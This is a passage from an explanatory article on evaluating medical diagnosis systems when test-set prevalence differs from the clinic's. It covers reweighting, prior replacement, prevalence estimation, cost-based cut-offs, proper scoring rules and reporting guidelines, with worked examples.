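To estimate how the system would score in the clinic, the evaluator gives each patient a weight:

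weight = share of such patients at the target prevalence / share of such patients in the test set

Each sick patient gets a weight of 0.10/0.50, or 0.2, and each healthy one gets 0.90/0.50, or 1.8. The evaluator multiplies each patient's result by that patient's weight, adds the products and divides by the sum of the weights. This raises the average probability given to the correct answer from 0.695 to 0.890. The true-positive and true-negative scores stay at 0.451 and 0.939 because patients in the same group have the same weight.

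Reweighting also removes the undercounting. The 100 sick patients now count as 20, and the weighted probabilities also add up to 20. Among patients with the finding, the 90 sick patients count as 18 and the 10 healthy patients also count as 18, so half of the weighted group is sick, which matches their probability of 0.50.

Reweighting makes the average less precise. A standard formula for the effective number of cases divides the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights, which here gives 200²/328, or about 122. The reweighted average is therefore about as precise as one from 122 patients collected in exactly the target mix, 12 of them sick. The true-positive score is as precise as before, since it still uses all 100 sick patients.

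*Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) reports a contest in which this kind of correction made a large difference. Eleven teams built systems to spot early cancerous changes in images of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition of the gullet that can lead to cancer. The full test set had 3,232 images with such changes and 23,176 without, a prevalence of 12%. The organisers expected routine surveillance to produce about one image with these changes for every 100 without. To match that ratio, they kept all the images without changes and drew a random sample of those with them, repeating the draw 1,000 times.

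With the cut-off set to catch 90% of the abnormal images, 32% of the winning system's alarms were correct on the full set. At the realistic prevalence, only 3.5% were, or about 28 false alarms for every correct one. Simply weighting the full-set results would have given almost the same answer. Those results imply that the system flagged about 27% of normal images, so with one abnormal image per 100 normal ones, 3.3% of its alarms would be correct. Prevalence also affected the ranking, as one team came first on the full set and another on the resampled sets on a summary measure of the trade-off between missed cases and false alarms.

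### Replacing the prior

A developer may instead want to know how well the system's evidence separates sick from healthy patients when a low prior isn't holding the probabilities down. The prior enters Bayes' rule only once, so the evaluator can swap it without rerunning the system:

new posterior odds = old posterior odds × (new prior odds / old prior odds)

Moving the prior from 0.10 to 0.50 changes the prior odds from 1/9 to 1, which multiplies every patient's posterior odds by 9. Both scores become 0.82, as in the first worked example. These scores describe the evidence and don't measure how the system would perform in a clinic, where the altered system would greatly overcount disease.

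If a developer has trained a model on equal numbers of sick and healthy people, a clinic with a prevalence of 10% can use the same formula to correct the model's probabilities, by dividing its posterior odds by 9. This won't reduce the false alarms in a contest like the one on Barrett's oesophagus, because it leaves the images in the same order. A cut-off that catches 90% of the abnormal images will still flag the same normal ones.

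When a patient can have only one of several diseases, the evaluator multiplies the probability of each disease, and of "no disease", by the ratio of its new prior to its old one. The evaluator then divides each result by their total so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose diseases A and B each have a prior of 0.05, and a patient's probabilities are 0.30 for A, 0.20 for B and 0.50 for no disease. With new priors of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50, the patient's probabilities become 0.54, 0.36 and 0.10.

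The shortcut fails in a noisy-OR network if the priors of several diseases change at once, because the diseases are alternative explanations for the same findings. In the earlier two-disease example, A and B each had a prior of 0.10, and a patient with the finding had a 0.36 probability of A. If both priors rise to 0.30, multiplying the odds for A gives 0.68, but the correct answer is 0.54 because B is also a more likely explanation now. The evaluator has to put the new priors into the network and run it again. In QMR-DT, the evaluator would also have to recalculate the leaks, since the team derived them from the priors.

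### Estimating an unknown prevalence

Both corrections require a target prevalence. Medical records or population studies may supply one. If they don't, an evaluator can estimate it from the system's own probabilities for a group of patients, even if nobody has confirmed their diagnoses. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, set out the procedure in 2002:

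1. Average the system's posterior probabilities over all the patients.
2. Use that average as the new prior, and correct every patient's original posterior accordingly.
3. Average the corrected posteriors, and repeat until the average stops changing.

On the enriched set, with the diagnoses hidden, the estimate starts at the assumed prior of 0.10 and rises to 0.256, 0.396, 0.462 and 0.486, approaching the true value of 0.50. The first step, 0.256, matches the undercount in the first worked example, 51 cases among 200 patients. More patients have the finding than a prevalence of 0.10 would predict, so each step raises the prior to fit them better.

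An older method uses the system's error rates. If a test has 90% sensitivity and 10% false positives, and half of all patients test positive, the prevalence π must satisfy 0.9π + 0.1(1 − π) = 0.5, which gives 0.50 in one step. Saerens and colleagues compared the two methods on three medical datasets. They trained neural networks on 50 cases from each of two classes and tested them on sets in which one class made up 20%:

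| Dataset | Iterative estimate | Estimate from error rates | Accuracy, uncorrected | Accuracy, iterative correction | Accuracy, true prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 24.8% | 31.3% | 67.4% | 76.3% | 78.3% |
| Breast cancer | 18.0% | 26.2% | 91.3% | 92.0% | 92.6% |
| Liver disorders | 24.6% | 21.5% | 68.0% | 75.7% | 79.1% |

The iterative estimate was closer in two of the three datasets, and correcting the prior improved accuracy in all three. But a rule that put every case in the larger class would have been 80% accurate, which is higher than any corrected network achieved for diabetes or liver disorders.

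The same paper includes a test of whether the prevalence has changed. It compares how probable the new data are under the estimated prevalence and under the original prior. In the one-finding example, the test statistic is 105, far above the 6.6 needed for significance at the 1% level. In the paper's simulations, the test detected every change in prevalence, the smallest of which was 10 percentage points, and gave no false alarms in ten runs without a change. The researchers advise correcting only after a significant result, because an unnecessary correction slightly lowered accuracy.

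The iterative method depends on the system being well calibrated for its original population. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) reports that the method has been hard to outperform when developers recalibrate the system first. The paper also presents a newer method that did consistently better, though the tests used standard image sets of handwritten digits and everyday objects rather than patient data.

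When a test set includes several diseases, the patients' findings may not be enough to work out how common each one is. *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification* (2025) requires that no disease's pattern of findings be a mixture of the others' patterns. Suppose the only recorded finding is present in 90% of patients with A, 10% with B and 50% with C. A group of 100 patients with C would then look the same as a group of 50 with A and 50 with B, and adding more patients would not help tell the two groups apart.

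Confirmed diagnoses give a safer estimate. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) describes a correction based on a pilot sample from the new site. The evaluator adds the same constant to the log-odds of every patient's probability, choosing it so that the average probability equals the share of pilot patients who had the disease. If the pilot sample had the same mix of cases as the enriched set, this would again multiply the odds by 9. The paper uses separate patients to fit the correction and to measure the results, so the system isn't scored on patients used to tune it.

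### Setting the cut-off from the costs

A doctor who has to decide whether to treat needs a cut-off, and it should come from the costs of the two possible mistakes. If a patient's probability of disease is p, the expected cost of not treating is p times the cost of a miss. The expected cost of treating is (1 − p) times the cost of a false alarm. Treatment is better when p is above:

cut-off = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

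If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the cut-off is 0.50. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is 0.10. Prevalence doesn't appear in the formula because the posterior probability already reflects it, so the formula works only if the probabilities are right for the doctor's patients.

The evaluator can then compare the total cost of different policies at each prevalence. The table counts a false alarm as 1 unit and covers 1,000 patients:

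| Prevalence | Cost of a miss | Treat patients with the finding | Treat nobody | Treat everybody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (clinic) | 1 | 100 | 100 | 900 |
| 10% (clinic) | 9 | 180 | 900 | 900 |
| 50% (enriched set) | 1 | 100 | 500 | 500 |
| 50% (enriched set) | 9 | 500 | 4,500 | 500 |

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, acting on the finding in the clinic is no better than treating nobody, because it prevents 90 misses but causes 90 false alarms. On the enriched set, it seems to reduce total harm by four fifths. If a miss is nine times as bad, the finding is very useful in the clinic, but on the enriched set it appears no better than treating everyone. An evaluator who calculated harm at the test set's prevalence would give the clinic the wrong advice in both cases.

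Two measures of harm are enough for a single disease, but a system that covers many diseases needs one for every way of mistaking one disease for another. Heckerman and Nathwani (1991), in *An Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathfinder*, estimated these for the lymph-node network. Its 60 or so diseases make about 3,600 pairs. They grouped diseases with the same treatment and outlook into 36 classes, which left 1,296 pairs, and avoided assessing most of those directly by breaking the harm into parts, such as unnecessary treatment or delay. The work still took about 60 hours. They measured all harm in micromorts, each a one-in-a-million chance of death, so that weeks of needless antibiotics and an untreated cancer were on the same scale.

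One evaluation compared two versions of Pathfinder on 53 cases. For each case, it took the diagnosis with the lowest expected cost under Pathfinder's probabilities and calculated how much worse that diagnosis was than the best one under Nathwani's probabilities for the same findings. The older version led to the best diagnosis in 47 cases and the newer one in 50. The improvement was worth roughly 300 micromorts per case, or about $6,000 at Nathwani's valuation of $20 per micromort. Nathwani's direct ratings of the two versions' probabilities differed by only about one point out of ten.

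Using an expert's probabilities as the standard avoids penalising a system for giving a disease a justified probability of 0.70 in a patient who turns out not to have it. However, Nathwani had also supplied the probabilities in Pathfinder. If Nathwani misjudged how common a disease was, the system and the standard could share the error, and the measured loss would then be zero.

### Scoring the probabilities themselves

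Reweighting does not cure the flaw in the 1996 score, which rewards overstatement. A program that gave every patient a probability of 0 would have a reweighted average of 0.90, slightly better than the 0.890 of the system in the example. Proper scores prevent this. The table shows two of them at the target prevalence: the Brier score from the first worked example and the logarithmic score, which is the average of −ln(probability given to the correct answer). For both, lower is better:

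| System | Average probability of the correct answer | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior of 0.10 | 0.890 | 0.055 | 0.18 |
| Prior of 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.090 | 0.33 |
| Probability of 0 for everyone | 0.90 | 0.10 | infinite |

The logarithmic score becomes infinite if a system gives a probability of 0 to even one disease that is present. That makes it good at exposing errors like QMR-DT's prior of zero for primary aldosteronism in men, but it also means a single case can outweigh all the others. The Brier score penalizes such errors less heavily.

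Even with a proper score, evaluators still need to weight the test cases to match the clinic. On the unweighted enriched set, the Brier score is 0.174 for the system with a prior of 0.10 and 0.090 for the one with a prior of 0.50. Lower scores are better, so the evaluator would choose the second system, which is the wrong one for the clinic.

Evaluators also have to check calibration at the target prevalence. A simple check is to add up the probabilities and compare the total with the number of sick patients. For 1,000 patients from the clinic, the example system's total is 100. If the system is calibrated, the standard deviation of the number of sick patients is the square root of the sum of p(1 − p), or about 7, so 85 to 115 sick patients would be unremarkable. On the enriched set, the total is 51 with a standard deviation of about 5, but 100 patients are actually sick, so a good system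 fails the check by a wide margin.

Habbema, Hilden and Bjerregaard developed formal tests of this kind in *The Measurement of Performance in Probabilistic Diagnosis*, using data from a study of computer-aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain. Their tests check for faults such as overconfidence and what they call size bias, the tendency to diagnose common diseases too often.

An enriched test set can make a system appear to have size bias. Suppose 80% of the clinic patients with certain findings have disease A and 20% have disease B, and the system correctly gives each patient a probability of 0.80 for A and 0.20 for B. If an evaluator collects 50 of these patients with each disease, the probabilities add up to 80 cases of A and 20 of B. The system seems to diagnose the common disease too often and the rare one too seldom. Giving each patient with A a weight of 1.6 and each patient with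 B a weight of 0.4 makes the predicted and actual totals match.

### Weighting several diseases at once

If patients can have more than one disease, weighting for each disease separately can give the wrong answer. Take the two-disease example again, and suppose the test set has 50 patients with each combination:

| Patients | Share in the clinic | Share in the test set | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
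| Neither disease | 0.81 | 0.25 | 3.24 |
| A only | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| B only | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Both | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.04 |

These weights give a true-negative score of 0.926 for A, which is correct for the clinic. If the evaluator had weighted only by whether patients have A, half of the patients without A would have had B, compared with 10% in the clinic, and the true-negative score would have been 0.81. With hundreds of diseases there are too many combinations to weight individually, so an evaluator would have to group them, for instance by the main disease and the number of others.

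Weighting can't correct for a group that is missing from the test set. Without any patients who have neither disease, the first weight in the table would be 0.81 divided by zero. The 50 patients with B alone give a true-negative score of 0.67 for A, but they provide no information about the disease-free patients, who make up 90% of the clinic's patients without A. The system gives a patient a probability of A of either 0.36 or 0.011, depending on the finding. If every disease-free patient had the finding, the clinic's true-negative score would be 0.64, and if none did, it would be 0.96. The test set is compatible with both scores. The same limit applies to QMR-DT's 23 teaching cases and to any set of published hospital cases in which everyone has a serious disease. Evaluators can fix this only by adding patients without the diseases.

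### Trying the corrections on 30 imaging tasks

Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues tested several of these corrections together in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*. They trained neural networks for 30 medical imaging tasks, such as classifying X-rays and endoscopy images, and drew test sets in which the most common class was between 1 and 10 times as frequent as the rarest. Their correction multiplies the network's outputs by a scale factor and adds a constant for each class. Both are fitted on cases weighted to match the expected prevalence. The correction requires an estimate of that prevalence but no labelled images from the new site.

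Without correction, the networks' calibration error grew with the change in prevalence. A popular method that adjusts only the scale of the networks' outputs didn't solve the problem, because no scale factor can make up for a wrong prior. The prevalence correction kept the error close to zero throughout and reduced the expected cost of the networks' decisions by 25% on average. These results held when the assumed prevalences were deliberately set slightly wrong.

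Even after correction, a network's accuracy on the development data didn't reliably predict its accuracy elsewhere. The accuracy of corrected networks changed by up to 0.41, as mentioned earlier, and that of uncorrected networks by at most 0.18. A corrected network can benefit from an uneven mix of classes, so its accuracy may change more when the mix does. The expected cost on the development data was a reliable guide to the cost elsewhere when it was calculated with the new prevalences.

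Godau and colleagues also found that only one of 53 earlier studies using the same data explicitly mentioned recalibration. A follow-up, *Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* (2025), reports that the new prevalences can be estimated accurately from the data, so the correction may not need an outside estimate.

These experiments tested the method under favourable conditions. The new test sets came from the same collections as the training images, so the number of cases in each class changed but the kinds of cases did not. The researchers warn that their method ignores changes in how a disease looks or how a hospital takes its images, and they call validation on real data from the new site indispensable.

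### When the kinds of patients have changed too

*Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) distinguishes label shift, in which only the prevalence changes, from conditional shift, in which the same disease produces different findings, for example because a hospital uses a different scanner. Reweighting by disease, replacing the prior and the iterative estimate all assume label shift. This assumption needs checking, because the patient studies showed that accuracy often varies with prevalence.

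Suppose the 100 healthy patients in the one-finding example include many with similar illnesses, and 30% of them have the finding instead of 10%. The sick patients are the same as before:

| Result on the enriched set | Ordinary healthy patients | Many similar illnesses |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighted average | 0.890 | 0.80 |
| True-negative score after replacing the prior | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Iterative estimate of prevalence (true value 0.50) | 0.50 | 0.625 |

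All three results are now wrong for a clinic with ordinary healthy patients, and the evaluator couldn't tell from the calculations. The iterative estimate is even less accurate if the clinic's own patients have the similar illnesses. With a true prevalence of 10%, 36% of the clinic's patients would have the finding, and the estimated prevalence would be 33%. With 200 such patients, the test for a change in prevalence would also give a highly significant result, even though the prevalence exactly matched the prior. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) states that detecting a change in prevalence requires confirmed diagnoses from before and after.

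A pilot sample with confirmed diagnoses would reduce the error in that clinic. Evaluators could shift every patient's log-odds by the same amount so that the average probability matches the clinic's 10% prevalence. This would correct the average but not how strongly the system weighs the finding. Patients with the finding would get a probability of about 27%, and 25% of them are sick. Patients without it would get 0.5%, which is still too low because 1.6% of them are sick.

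If the evaluator has recorded each patient's type, stratifying can fix the problem. For example, the finding might be present in 5% of people with no illness and 55% of those with a similar illness. These two groups are equally common among the test set's patients without the disease, so 30% of those patients have the finding. The clinic sees nine people with no illness for every one with a similar illness, so only 10% have it there. Weighting people with no illness by 3.24, those with a similar illness by 0.36 and those with the disease by 0.2 returns the average to 0.890. The estimate is less precise, because the 200 weighted patients provide only about as much information as 75 unweighted ones.

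Stratifying also works for sick patients. Weighting mild and severe cases separately revealed the low prior that a ward full of severe cases had hidden. But the evaluator needs to know how common each kind of patient is in the clinic, and can correct only for differences that someone has recorded. *Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* describes a partly automatic version, which uses unlabelled data to estimate the new sizes of unknown subgroups within each class. It relies on the assumption that only those sizes change. Neither method helps if the findings change within a subgroup, as they might with a new scanner.

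The alternative is a fresh sample of consecutive patients from the clinic, and even a small one is useful. A sample of 200 would include about 20 sick patients, too few to measure sensitivity well, but the evaluator could use the 180 healthy ones to estimate, to within about 4 percentage points, how often the finding occurs without the disease. That is enough to tell 10% from 30%. The evaluator could then combine this estimate with the sensitivity from the enriched set, provided the sick patients are similar in both samples.

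If confirming every diagnosis is too expensive, the evaluator can confirm a random sample and weight each patient by the inverse of their chance of being chosen. Of 1,000 clinic patients, 180 would have the finding and 820 would not. Suppose the evaluator confirms the diagnosis in all 180 but in only 82 of the others. The first group contains 90 sick patients and the second probably just one. Without weights, sensitivity would seem to be 90/91, or 99%. Only one in ten patients without the finding was checked, so the sick one counts as ten, which lowers sensitivity to the correct 90%. The estimate is rough because the correction depends on a single patient.

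### What evaluators should report

Readers can make these corrections themselves only if evaluators publish enough detail. The FDA's guidance on image-reading software, which is final but not legally binding, goes furthest on enrichment. It recommends reporting:

- the numbers of diseased and normal cases, and how the researchers established who had the disease
- the distribution of cases by features that may affect performance, such as lesion size, disease stage and other diseases present
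- how the patients compare with the population in which doctors will use the software
- performance for each important group, with confidence intervals

The guidance points out that enrichment biases predictive values (the shares of positive and negative results that are correct) and that correcting them requires a prevalence estimate from outside the study. It allows developers to add difficult cases from the intended population, but advises against choosing cases by how the software performed on them. A developer who did that could make the software look as good or as bad as they wanted. The guidance also discourages reusing test cases, because developers may tune the software to them.

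Two broader guidelines cover AI systems. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) covers studies of how accurately these systems diagnose disease. TRIPOD+AI has a 27-item checklist for models that predict a diagnosis or a patient's future health, whether they use machine learning or older statistical methods.

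For a probabilistic diagnosis system tested on an enriched set, a short checklist would be:

1. State the assumed prior, test prevalence and target prevalence for each disease, and where each figure came from.
2. Describe how you chose the cases, including how severe the disease was and what the patients without it had instead.
3. Give the true-positive and true-negative scores separately for each disease, with the number of patients behind each.
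4. Give a proper score and a calibration check, both weighted to the target prevalence, and the effective number of cases after weighting.
5. If you replaced the prior, show the results before and after.
6. Name the cut-off and the costs that justify it.
7. Report results by type of patient, and list any types that the clinic sees but the test set lacks.
8. Publish each case's probabilities and true diagnoses where privacy allows, so that others can reweight them for their own clinics.
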